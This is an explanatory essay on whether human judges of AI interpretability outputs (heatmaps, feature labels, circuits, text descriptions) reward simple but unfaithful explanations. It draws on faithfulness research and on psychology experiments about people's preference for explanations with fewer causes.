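# Why Human Judges of AI Interpretability May Reward Simple but Unfaithful Explanations

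## Simple, plausible and faithful explanations of an AI model

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how an AI model arrives at its outputs. Modern models need explaining because nobody writes their rules by hand. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model performs well, and people can't read those numbers as reasons. Researchers have built tools that describe a model's workings in pictures, labels, diagrams or prose. People often judge whether these explanations are correct by looking at them and asking whether they make sense. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observed that much of the field's evaluation came down to "you'll know it when you see it." They thought this was reasonable as a first check but too weak for comparing methods.

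Readers can prefer a short, tidy explanation of a model to an accurate one. This matters because developers now rely on explanations of models when something has gone wrong. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes investigations at the AI company Anthropic into unwanted behavior by its models. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and investigators who accept a simple but false explanation will fix the wrong thing.

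### What interpretability tools produce

Anything these tools produce is called an interpretability output, and four forms are common. A heatmap colors the parts of an input that mattered most to the model's answer, such as the dog in a photograph that the model labels "Siberian husky". *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heatmaps of one such photograph, one for the evidence that it shows a husky and one for the evidence that it shows a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not how the model used it, so a reader who sees only the husky heatmap may supply their own account of how the model used the evidence.

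A feature label is a short phrase attached to one recurring pattern inside a model. In its model Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic gave the label "Golden Gate Bridge" to a pattern that responds to mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek and other languages.

A circuit is a diagram of how patterns of activity inside a model influence one another on the way to an output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents a circuit for this answer that runs from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. To check the diagram, the researchers suppressed the Texas patterns and switched on the California ones, and the model answered Sacramento.

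A text description is ordinary prose about the model's internal state at one moment. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) generates these descriptions with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of language models in which one turns the internal state into text and the other rebuilds the state from that text. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 receives the first line of a rhyming couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The description of the model's state at the end of that line already mentions "rabbit", the word that ends the second line.

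"Internal state" has a precise meaning. A language model works through its input in layers, and at each layer and each position in the text it holds a long list of numbers, the activation. A feature is a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions among those numbers, that researchers take to stand for a concept. To find features, many of them train a second network, the sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum:

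h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here h is the activation, each d is a feature's direction and each f measures how active that feature is. Training pushes the network to match h closely while keeping nearly every f at zero, so only a few features account for any one activation. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this method to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

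The training produces features without names. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a label. This step introduces human ideas of what makes a good description.

Some researchers dispute that features are the right unit. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers can interpret most of a network's neurons (its individual computing units) without a second network to untangle them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons are concisely describable and predictable. Researchers must still check a neuron's description against the neuron, so the problem of judging explanations remains whether they use features or neurons.

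### A loan model with two reasons for refusal

An invented example keeps the issues apart. Suppose a bank runs 1,000 loan applications through a model. The model refuses everyone whose income falls below a threshold, which accounts for 300 people. It also refuses anyone who has moved home in the past year, and that catches another 100 people whose incomes are high enough. Two explanations are on offer:

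- Explanation A: the model refuses applicants with low incomes.
- Explanation B: the model refuses applicants with low incomes, and it also refuses applicants who have moved home in the past year.

A reader who used A to predict the model's decisions would be right for 900 of the 1,000 applicants, or 90%, while one who used B would be right for all of them.

All of A's errors, 10% of cases, fall on the 100 people refused for having moved. A is correct for every low-income applicant and for everyone the model accepts. Rudin argues that if a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, nobody can trust the explanations or the model behind them. That seems a little strong for the loan case, since A remains a true account of 300 refusals. But an auditor couldn't tell from A that there were another 100.

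A reader would probably rate A higher, if the experiments on people's preference for fewer causes apply to a case like this. A is shorter and matches what most people already expect of a lender, while B adds a condition that looks a bit arbitrary.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. In the psychology experiments, a simpler explanation is one that cites fewer causes; for interpretability outputs, it is one with fewer parts or conditions. Coherence is how well the parts of an explanation fit with each other and with what the reader already believes. Explanation A is simpler than B and probably more coherent, but only B is faithful.

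Researchers measure simplicity in several ways. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) mentions the size of the explaining model. Rudin considers sparsity, the use of few variables, often useful for tabular data because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) count the rules and conditions in explanations made of if-then rules.

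Faithfulness is harder to pin down, partly because a related word, fidelity, often covers something weaker. For Lakkaraju and Bastani the fidelity of an explanation E of a model B is

fidelity = 1 − L(E, B)

where L is the average disagreement between the outputs of E and the outputs of B. In the loan case explanation A has a fidelity of 0.9 and explanation B a fidelity of 1. But two procedures can agree on every output and work differently inside. Imagine that the people who had moved home were also exactly the people with no landline. An explanation citing low income and missing landlines would then score a perfect 1, and it would be false.

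Lakkaraju and Bastani prove a general version of this, that an explanation can match a model perfectly and still leave out the features that would make a user distrust it. Conversely, Rudin shows that an explanation can cite a feature the model doesn't use. A rule that cites race can mimic fairly well a model that predicts rearrest only from age and criminal history, because both are correlated with race. Explanation B is therefore faithful because the example stipulates the model's rule, which nobody can do for a real neural network, and not because B scores perfectly.

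### Why human judgment measures plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard statement of the difference between convincing (plausible) and accurate (faithful) explanations in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. A system can have either property without the other. For example, a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will learn to write similar ones, which need not reflect the reasoning of the model that made the decision. They also describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

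They argue that tests of faithfulness should not include human judgments of an explanation's quality. To judge whether an explanation matches the model, a person would have to know how the model works, and a person who knew that would not need the explanation. Without that knowledge, a person can judge only the explanation's plausibility, or whether it sounds right.

In the loan example, someone who has never seen the model could score explanations A and B out of ten. If a simpler model that refuses loans based on income alone then took its place, A would be faithful and B would be false. The scores would presumably stay the same, because the explanations themselves would not have changed.

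Readers' marks can carry some information about whether an explanation is true, because readers know things about the world. If most lending models do refuse applicants mainly because of income, a plausible explanation is more likely to be true. But this information comes from the reader's general knowledge of lending, so it doesn't help when a model does something odd, which is often what people want an explanation to reveal.

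Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) add in *From Plausible to Actionable* that plausibility depends on who is judging. A doctor may spot flawed reasoning in a medical explanation that impresses a layperson. But even the doctor is mainly judging whether the medicine is sound, rather than whether the explanation matches how the model reasons. If a model reasons badly about medicine, a faithful explanation will show that bad reasoning, and a doctor may well rate it poorly.

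Jacovi and Goldberg apply the rule to two less obvious kinds of human influence. The first is an answer key written by people, because tests that compare an explanation with what people say the model should have relied on will penalize faithful accounts of the model's mistakes. The second is users' success at their own task. In the paper's thought experiment, a tool highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users come to trust the nicer-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, even though every heatmap misrepresents the model's reasoning.

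A common way to test heatmaps without human judges is erasure, which deletes the words that the heatmap marks as most important and checks whether the model's output changes. The test assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that these assumptions hold for large language models, which may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is deleted. Sun (2026) explains in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions.

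Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, and they ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or regions of the input. Their circularity argument does not apply when someone builds a model around a known rule, as in the loan example, because a judge can then compare the explanation with the rule.

### Evaluating with experts, with other people, or with nobody

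Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and how real the task is.

Application-grounded evaluation has experts use explanations in real tasks. It is the slowest and most expensive option. A tool meant to help doctors diagnose a disease would be tested by checking whether doctors diagnose better with it, and Doshi-Velez and Kim want the comparison to include explanations written by other humans. At the bank, loan officers might use A or B to look for unfair refusals.

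Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks and usually lay participants, which makes larger samples affordable. In a forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they use an explanation to predict the model's output on a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they work out what would have to change in the input to change the output. Participants can choose between A and B without checking what the loan model does, whereas forward simulation has a right answer, which is the model's actual output. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore list forward simulation among the ways of measuring fidelity, even though people take part in it, but they rule out using people's opinions of an explanation.

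Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal proxy for quality, such as sparsity, and computes it, so the result depends on the proxy. A scores better on number of conditions (one against two), while B scores better on agreement with the model (1,000 against 900). Doshi-Velez and Kim would allow sparsity as a measure only if experiments with people had already shown it was appropriate. If those experiments asked people which explanations they liked, a preference for short explanations would be built into a test that looks objective.

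### Leaving things out

Brevity is not in itself a fault. Rudin observes that a completely faithful explanation of a model would be the model itself, and nobody could read a network with billions of parameters. Any readable explanation therefore has to omit something, and what matters is whether the reader can tell that it does.

If explanation A included the sentence "This covers 300 of the 400 refusals; the others have a different cause," it would still name only one cause, but an auditor would know that 100 refusals remain to be explained. Without that sentence, A reads like a complete account.

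Lindsey and colleagues work in the spirit of the amended version. Their circuits come from a replacement model that only approximates Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they add "error nodes" to the graph for what the features fail to capture. They report that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also describe their published diagrams as highly distilled and subjective simplifications, and provide the fuller graphs so that readers can check them. A feature label alone is too short to include such caveats. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's notes on the 2024 work, objects that most of the time the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The label describes the feature's strongest responses, but a reader will naturally take it to cover all of them.

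An explanation can mislead people by leaving out important factors. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a classifier for bail decisions that relied on race and gender, then generated an explanation that omitted both and cited more acceptable factors, such as earlier time in jail. Participants with expertise in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw this explanation than when they saw its actual rules. The researchers designed the explanation to mislead, and they attribute the effect to the presence or absence of race and gender, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of length. Someone could publish Explanation A without intending to mislead, because they honestly prefer the shorter account, and it would still omit the 100 applicants who had moved home.

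## How strongly people prefer explanations with fewer causes

Psychologists have measured how strongly people prefer explanations with fewer causes by asking them to explain everyday behavior or diagnose imaginary patients. These studies did not involve AI models, so applying their results to heatmaps, feature labels and circuits relies on analogy.

### The pregnancy example

Read and Marcus-Newhall (1993) told people about Cheryl, who felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. One explanation was that she was pregnant. The other was that she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a virus. Participants rated the pregnancy explanation higher, whether asked how good or how probable the explanations were.

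The experiment tested a prediction of the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence. *Explanatory coherence* (Thagard, 1989) proposed seven principles for how well hypotheses and evidence fit together, and *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard, 1997) revised them. A hypothesis coheres with the evidence it explains, and hypotheses that jointly explain something cohere with each other. The degree of coherence is inversely proportional to the number of propositions the explanation needs. If it takes three hypotheses to explain a symptom, the link between each hypothesis and the symptom is a third as strong as it would be for one hypothesis that explains the symptom alone.

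Thagard wrote a program called ECHO that applies these principles. It represents each proposition as a unit in a network, where coherent propositions strengthen each other and conflicting ones suppress each other, and it updates the units until they settle. Thagard and Kunda (1997), in *Making Sense of People*, report that ECHO reproduced Read and Marcus-Newhall's results and conclude that people explain others' behavior in a way that maximizes coherence.

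*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) points out that people may have preferred the pregnancy explanation because it was more probable, not because it was simpler. Suppose that pregnancy, mononucleosis, giving up exercise and a virus each had a 10% chance of being true of Cheryl, independently of one another. The chance of the last three together would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Pregnancy would be 100 times more likely, so someone who cared only about probability would choose it. Read and Marcus-Newhall had collected participants' own probabilities for the individual causes, and in every set of materials, multiplying the three gave a lower figure than participants assigned to the single cause. The study therefore can't show whether simplicity or probability explains the preference.

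### One disease or two

To tell whether people prefer an explanation because it has fewer causes or because it is more likely, a researcher needs a case in which two causes together are more likely than one. Lombrozo built such cases from invented diseases so that participants' medical knowledge would not affect their answers.

Participants played a doctor on the planet Zorg, home to 750 aliens. An alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes sore minttels but never spots, and a Humel infection always causes spots but never sore minttels. Nothing else is known to cause either symptom. Participants picked the "most satisfying explanation" from six options, which were each disease alone and each pair of diseases. The main choice was between Tritchet's syndrome alone and Morad's disease together with a Humel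 infection.

In Experiment 1, with 48 students, some participants had no information about how common the diseases were, and 96% of them chose Tritchet's syndrome, the simpler explanation. The others chose between two single diseases that each caused both symptoms, one present in 50 aliens and the other in 73, and 92% picked the more common one. So people valued both simplicity and probability when the two did not conflict.

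Among participants who preferred one disease to two, 39% said one disease was more likely, another 39% said it was enough to account for the symptoms, and only 17% mentioned simplicity. The appeal to likelihood was reasonable. If each disease affected 50 of the 750 aliens, an alien would have a 1 in 15 chance of having Tritchet's and a 1 in 225 chance of having both of the others. Experiment 1 has the same ambiguity as the pregnancy study, because participants could have assumed that the diseases were about equally common.

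Experiment 2 removed the ambiguity by giving the number of aliens with each disease. Each of 144 students read one of eight versions. Tritchet's always affected 50 aliens, while the other two diseases ranged from rare to very common. Depending on the version, having Tritchet's was anywhere from 15 times as likely as having both of the others to one-tenth as likely. The students had to work out the chance of having both diseases themselves.

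Overall, 71% chose the single disease. The share fell as the pair of diseases became more likely, but 39% still chose the single disease when the pair was 10 times as likely.

### How much extra evidence a second cause needs

In one version, 50 aliens have Tritchet's syndrome, 268 have Morad's disease and 280 have a Humel infection. If the diseases occur independently, the probabilities are:

P(Tritchet's) = 50/750 ≈ 0.067

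P(Morad's and Humel) = 268/750 × 280/750 ≈ 0.357 × 0.373 ≈ 0.133

That is 50 aliens with Tritchet's against about 100 with both of the other diseases. The diseases always produce their effects, so all of these aliens have both symptoms, and the two-disease explanation is about twice as likely to be right. Someone who went by the frequencies alone would give Tritchet's a probability of about one third, but 67% of the participants who read this version chose it.

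Lombrozo describes the gap with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds a person starts with (the prior odds) by the strength of the evidence. Suppose people start out favoring the simpler explanation by 4 to 1:

4 × (0.067 / 0.133) ≈ 4 × 1/2 = 2

The odds are now 2 to 1 in favor of Tritchet's, a probability of 67%, so it has become the favored explanation. Nothing in the story justifies giving Tritchet's this initial advantage, since the frequencies already reflect how common each disease is.

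The factor of 4 comes from fitting a curve to the choices in all eight versions:

ln(odds of choosing the simpler explanation) = a + b × ln(P(simpler) / P(complex))

If the share of people choosing each explanation matched its probability, *a* would be 0 and *b* would be 1. A *b* below 1 would mean that people gave the frequencies too little weight, and an *a* above 0 would mean that they favored the simpler explanation even when the frequencies favored neither. Lombrozo estimated *b* at about 0.8, which was not reliably different from 1, and *a* at about 1.3. Since e^1.3 is roughly 3.7, the prior odds are nearly 4 to 1 in favor of the simpler explanation, a prior probability of 79%. The 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 6 for the odds and 69% to 86% for the probability.

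The table compares these calculations with people's choices in five of the eight versions. It includes Experiment 3, which repeated four versions on a computer.

| Odds of one disease against two | Chose one disease, Experiment 2 | Chose one disease, Experiment 3 | Expected from frequencies alone | Expected with a 4-to-1 head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 94% | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| 9:10 | 89% | 59% | 47% | 78% |
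| 2:3 | 61% | not run | 40% | 73% |
| 1:2 | 67% | 56% | 33% | 67% |
| 1:10 | 39% | 41% | 9% | 29% |

The 79% describes the group rather than any one person. Each participant chose once, and everyone who thought Tritchet's was 67% likely could sensibly have picked it. The calculation assumes that the share of people choosing an explanation reflects the probability the group assigns to it. A mixture of people who ignored the frequencies and people who used them well might produce a similar curve. In the bottom row, more people stuck with one disease than the head start predicts, which may be a sign of such a mixture, but only 18 people read that version in Experiment 2.

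Seventeen of the 144 participants also seem to have misread the task, thinking, for example, that a disease that "never causes purple spots" would prevent another disease from causing them. Excluding these participants lowers the estimated prior slightly, to 76%.

### Why stating the probability matters

Lombrozo tested whether participants favored a single disease because they couldn't multiply probabilities. On a separate math problem, 69% answered correctly, and those who did were hardly more likely to choose two diseases than those who didn't.

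Another possibility is that people think having one disease makes a second less likely, in which case the pair would be rarer than the multiplication suggests. In *Simplicity in Explanation*, an earlier report on this research, Lombrozo and Rutstein (2004) found that 80% of 20 students thought this about diseases with similar symptoms. But most of the same students thought that someone who has read one book is more likely to have read another on a similar topic. Lombrozo and Rutstein therefore rewrote the puzzle, replacing diseases that cause symptoms with books that teach facts. In both versions, 46% of participants chose a single cause.

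This suggests that beliefs about diseases occurring together don't explain the preference, but the test was fairly weak. It used the 2:3 odds, at which the frequencies alone would lead 40% to choose the single cause, so there was little preference left to explain. For the 2007 paper, Lombrozo asked another 20 students about diseases without mentioning similar symptoms, and they split evenly.

Experiment 4 also used the 2:3 version, with 48 new students. One group read how many aliens had each combination of diseases, including the roughly 73 who had the two diseases that together explained Treda's symptoms. Only 17% of this group chose the single disease, compared with 61% in Experiment 2. The other group did not see these counts, but had to choose the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one. In that group, 46% chose the single disease, which was not reliably different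 from the 61% in Experiment 2.

So stating the probability of the pair of diseases had a large effect, but asking for the most likely explanation had at most a modest one. Among people asked for the most likely explanation, those who chose the single disease got the math problem wrong more often. Some of them may have relied on simplicity because they couldn't do the calculation.

The finding fits an earlier study that seemed to contradict Lombrozo's. Lagnado (1994) gave a similar problem to 20 computer science graduate students and told them the probability of having both diseases. Most chose the more probable explanation, whether it was simple or complex, and found the two equally good when they were equally probable. None preferred the simpler explanation when it was less probable.

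Lagnado warned against drawing strong conclusions from this because the graduate students were unusually comfortable with probability and each saw all three versions of the problem, which made the experiment's purpose fairly obvious. Lombrozo doesn't mention any special training for the students in Experiment 4, and each saw only one version, but most of them also followed the stated probability. The stated probability is therefore a more likely cause than the graduate students' background or the repeated questions.

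Readers of interpretability outputs are usually in a situation closer to Experiment 2. A feature label doesn't come with the probability that it is right, or the probability that a longer label nobody wrote would be right. If the analogy holds, simplicity has the most influence under these conditions.

### Which causes people count

Lombrozo's puzzles gave no causes for the diseases themselves, so a preference for fewer causes and a preference for fewer *unexplained* causes predicted the same answers. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (Pacer and Lombrozo, 2017) separated the two preferences.

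Pacer and Lombrozo give the example of a patient, Billy, who is tired and has been losing weight. One explanation is that Billy has insomnia and a poor appetite, which arose independently. Another is that depression caused both the insomnia and the poor appetite. The second explanation has three causes and the first has two, but the second leaves only the depression unexplained, while the first leaves both the insomnia and the poor appetite unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo call having few causes in total "node simplicity" and having few unexplained causes "root simplicity".

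They tested the idea with another set of alien diseases. In one condition, symptoms appeared only when an alien had both Tritchet's disease and Morad's disease, and Hummel's disease could cause both. Here, 83% of participants chose the explanation in which Hummel's had caused the other two, even though it named three diseases instead of two. In a comparison condition, Tritchet's alone caused the symptoms, and Hummel's could cause Tritchet's. Each explanation then had one unexplained cause, and 44% of participants chose the longer one, which was not reliably different from an even split.

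People might have chosen the three-disease explanation because they thought two diseases were unlikely to arise together by chance. In a second experiment, Pacer and Lombrozo therefore showed participants 120 aliens, marked with the diseases each had, before asking for an explanation. People still chose the explanation with one unexplained cause more often than the frequencies warranted. The fitted prior for that explanation was 69%, or odds of a little over 2 to 1.

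The preference was stronger when the root cause led to its effects more consistently. In another experiment, Pacer and Lombrozo varied how consistently Hummel's led to the other diseases, but kept the explanation with two independent diseases twice as likely. Even when the link was weak, 52.5% of people chose Hummel's, compared with the 33% expected from the frequencies.

Pacer and Lombrozo recruited participants online and excluded between 43% and 57% of them in each experiment, mostly for failing reading checks. The results may therefore not apply to less careful readers, although the main results were similar under looser exclusion rules. Few participants in any experiment gave simplicity as the reason for their choice.

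This makes it harder to judge which interpretability outputs will seem simple, because counting the parts may not be enough. Readers might prefer a circuit diagram with twenty parts that all trace back to one source to a diagram with three unrelated sources, though these experiments didn't use circuit diagrams.

### How a simple explanation changes memory

Experiment 3 in Lombrozo's paper examined what happens after someone has chosen an explanation. For each disease, 108 students saw 75 aliens instead of reading the frequencies. The aliens were spread over ten screens that lasted two seconds each, and marks showed which aliens had the disease. The students then explained Treda's symptoms and estimated how common each disease was.

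The preference for one disease was smaller than in Experiment 2, with a fitted prior of 68%. But people who chose the single disease overestimated its frequency more than people who chose two diseases. The single disease affected about 7% of the aliens. When the two-disease explanation was twice as likely, the average estimates were 19% among people who chose one disease and 8% among those who chose two. When it was 10 times as likely, the estimates were 29% and 10%.

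The two conditions together showed a clear effect, but the gap at 10 times was not statistically reliable on its own, since only 11 people in that condition had chosen the single disease. The two groups did not differ reliably in their estimates for the other two diseases, so the people who chose one disease were not just bad at estimating.

Overestimating the disease could have led people to choose it, rather than the other way round. Pacer and Lombrozo tested this by varying whether 168 people explained or estimated first. When the evidence did not favor the explanation with one unexplained cause, people who chose it had more distorted memories if they had explained first, so making the choice contributed to the distortion. If this effect carries over to studying AI models, an investigator who settles early on a simple account of a model may later remember the evidence for it as stronger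 than it was.

### What "regardless of accuracy" gets wrong

Lombrozo interprets theories like Thagard's as predicting that people will choose the simpler explanation whatever the frequencies are. Lagnado's approach predicts that they will choose it only when it is more probable. The results fall between these predictions: people chose the single disease less often as the evidence against it grew, and 83% rejected it in Experiment 4 when they could read how common the pair of diseases was. The claim that people prefer simple explanations "regardless of accuracy" is therefore an overstatement. When people had to work out the probabilities themselves, they behaved as a group as if the complex explanation had to be roughly two to four times as likely as the simple one for them to favor the two equally. In some other settings, people prefer the more complex explanation.

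The loan model differs from the alien puzzles in two ways. First, Treda's diagnosis concerns one case, whereas an explanation of the loan model is a general rule. Lombrozo leaves open whether people apply the same preference to general rules. Second, Tritchet's syndrome accounted for everything the doctor could see, and its only weakness was that it was less likely. Explanation A, which cites only low income, does not account for 100 refusals. An auditor who knew about those refusals would have a reason to reject A that Lombrozo's participants did not have for rejecting Tritchet's.

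## Why people oversimplify, and when they prefer complexity

Lombrozo's alien puzzles measured how strongly people favor a single cause, but not how they arrive at it. Some later experiments partly explain how they do, while others have found a preference for explanations with more causes.

### Ignoring what is absent

In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo used puzzles to find out what people compare when they choose between one cause and two. In a puzzle like theirs, an antique clock runs slow and also skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs always cause both problems. Worn gears always cause slow running, and a winding malfunction always causes skipped hours.

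Someone might compare the spring-plugs (A) with the gears (B) and the winding malfunction (C) together, without considering whether the faults each explanation leaves out are also present. Or they might compare "A, but not B or C" with "B and C, but not A". Vrantsidis and Lombrozo call "A" an agnostic explanation, because it leaves open whether the other causes are present, and "A, but not B or C" an atheist one, because it rules them out.

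If the faults occur independently and each affects 20% of clocks, both comparisons favor the single cause, but if each affects 80%, the two comparisons give different results.

| Share of clocks with each fault | Ignoring absences: A against B and C | Counting absences: only A against only B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% against 4% | 12.8% against 3.2% |
| 80% | 80% against 64% | 3.2% against 12.8% |

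The last two figures come from multiplying in the chance that a fault is missing:

P(A, not B, not C) = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032

P(B and C, not A) = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128

The faults always produce their effects, so the clock's behavior gives no further reason to choose between the two explanations. Counting absences makes the complex explanation four times as likely.

Among 1,000 clocks, for example, 800 would have misplaced spring-plugs and 640 would have both of the other faults. Both totals include the 512 clocks with all three faults. Only 32 clocks would have misplaced spring-plugs alone, while 128 would have just the other two faults. If each fault has probability p, the odds for the single cause are 1/p when we ignore absent faults, which always favors the single cause. When we count absent faults, the odds are (1 − p)/p, which favors the single cause only when p is below 50%.

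In the first study, 291 adults in the United States rated such pairs on a scale from 5 (the simple explanation was far more likely) to −5 (the complex one was). The question named the absent faults, so anyone reading it literally had to take them into account. That reader would favor the simple explanation when faults were rare and the complex one equally strongly when they were common. The average rating favored the simple explanation in both cases, at 1.84 for rare faults and 1.13 for common ones. Among the 96 participants whose answers allowed a classification, 43% always favored the simple explanation, and 14% switched to the complex one when faults were common, as the arithmetic requires.

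Participants' own beliefs about how common such faults are in real life did not predict their answers. The bias toward the simple explanation remained in a follow-up study that asked people to rate all eight combinations of present and absent causes. This format made it hard to miss that "only A" and "A with B" were different possibilities.

### What reduced the error

People paid more attention to absences that affected the outcome. In the second study, 389 people read about three factory machines. Machine A takes 4 ounces of oil, and machines B and C take 2 ounces each. Exactly 4 ounces are missing from the store-room. Refilling all three machines would have used 8 ounces, so the amount missing depends on which machines nobody refilled. In a comparison version, machine A takes both mineral and synthetic oil, B takes only mineral oil and C takes only synthetic. Both kinds of oil are missing,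 and refilling extra machines would not change that.

When refills were common, the average preference for the simple explanation was 1.67 in the comparison version and 0.72 in the version where absences mattered. The share of people who switched correctly between rare and common causes rose from 16% to 34%. Of the explanations people wrote themselves, 23% mentioned an absent cause when absences mattered, compared with 4% when they did not.

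Giving each absence a name had a larger effect. In the third study, with 302 people, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo described machines that were either on or off, or machines that were in a high-power or low-power mode. Both modes used some electricity, so "machine B is off" became "machine B is in low-power mode". With named modes, the average rating went from 2.19 when high power was rare to −1.89 when it was common, almost a full reversal. With machines that were on or off, it went from 2.52 to −0.90.

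The difference between the two versions is harder to interpret than these averages suggest. The size of the reversal differed between them by a statistically reliable amount when participants judged how common each combination was in general, but not when they judged probabilities in light of the electricity used. Naming the modes also gave both explanations three causes, so neither was simpler any more. People might like shorter explanations because they are easier to process, and this version would have removed that advantage too.

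Ignoring absences is often sensible. If Alice gets a glass of water, it is enough to say that she was thirsty. Nobody adds that she was not watering plants or putting out a fire, because the list would never end. Some participants seem to have used a rule of thumb instead of thinking about absences at all. One wrote that the complex explanation required "two separate events as opposed to one single event".

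However, this mechanism can't explain the whole preference. Most of Lombrozo's participants still chose the single disease when the pair was twice as likely even in a calculation that ignored absences.

### A liking for efficient means

In *Doing things efficiently* (2024), University of Waterloo psychologists Claudia Sehl, Stephanie Denison and Ori Friedman propose that people prefer simple explanations because they like to reach any goal with few means, and explaining an event is one such goal. They ran seven experiments with 2,820 participants and registered their plans in advance, according to Neuroscience News' *Why We’re Wired to Love Simple Solutions*.

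In *BRAIN LESSONS*, Rost describes the first experiment. Gozo flies are usually gray, but they turn purple if they eat a mineral called calion, or if they eat both alion and balion. Some participants chose the most appealing explanation for why a fly was purple, and others chose the most appealing way to turn a fly purple. Both groups preferred the single mineral.

Someone feeding a fly doesn't need to estimate how often flies eat calion in the wild, so beliefs about which causes are rare can't explain why people preferred calion as a method. Those beliefs could still explain why people preferred it as an explanation, in which case people would have favored calion both times, but for different reasons.

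Across the experiments, statistical information about the causes often weakened people's preference for simple ones and sometimes reversed it. In another task, exposure to ancon turned rocks purple 90% of the time and exposure to bancon made them rough 90% of the time, while cancon did both 65% of the time. If ancon and bancon work independently, using them together produces both effects 81% of the time. Given figures like these, people became more willing to choose the pair, both as an explanation and as a way to produce both effects.

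*Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* tested whether simplicity is a mental shortcut, in two studies with 766 people. Participants relied on simplicity more when their goal was accuracy than when it was efficiency, and relying on it was associated with slower but more accurate judgments. These results count against the suggestion that people favor simple explanations mainly to save mental effort. They largely don't affect Sehl, Denison and Friedman's proposal in *Doing things efficiently*, because efficiency there means using few causes rather than saving mental effort.

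### When more causes look better

Zemla, Sloman and colleagues (2017) suspected that artificial puzzles produced the preference for a single cause, so they asked people about real events instead. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) describes their experiments. One question was why China's population was not falling after 35 years of a one-child policy. One answer was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural populations. Another was that people were living longer and wealthier couples could pay the fine. Participants preferred an answer that combined the two. In a study of explanations from websites such as Reddit, more complex explanations also received higher quality ratings, even after adjustment for the number of effects to be explained.

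The combined answer can't be more probable than either half, because it is true only if both halves are. People presumably liked it because it explained more of the puzzle. Exemptions, longer lives and fines can also all add to the population at once. In the alien and clock puzzles, by contrast, the single cause and the pair of causes were competing explanations, and either was sufficient.

In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo had 544 adults compare one-cause and two-cause explanations under three causal arrangements. The preference for one cause was strongest when there were two separate effects to explain, as with the clock. It was modest when the two causes had to act together to produce a single effect. When either cause could produce a single effect alone, people preferred the explanation with two causes.

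The Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations* suggests one reason extra causes sometimes help. When a cause works only some of the time, a second cause can raise the chance of the effect. If each of two causes has a 70% chance of producing an effect by itself, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91%. If each cause always succeeds, adding another doesn't change the chance of the effect. Liquin and Lombrozo found that stating matched probabilities for the two explanations weakened the preference for simplicity and sometimes reversed the preference for complexity. Both preferences therefore seem to depend partly on the probabilities people assume when none are given.

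Lim and Oppenheimer offer another way to reconcile the findings. They propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains, which they call complexity matching. They tested this with made-up events, such as a university having a great year. The simple version of this event gave one piece of good news, and the complex version gave three.

- In the first study, 286 people said how complex a satisfying explanation would need to be, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 5.59 for complex events and 4.95 for simple ones.
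- In the second, 201 people wrote explanations. Raters judged those for complex events to be more complex (4.53 against 4.04 on a ten-point scale), and they were longer, but they did not cite reliably more causes.
- In the third, 523 people rated explanations that participants in the second study had written. Each extra point of complexity raised satisfaction by 0.52 points for complex events and by 0.24 points for simple ones.
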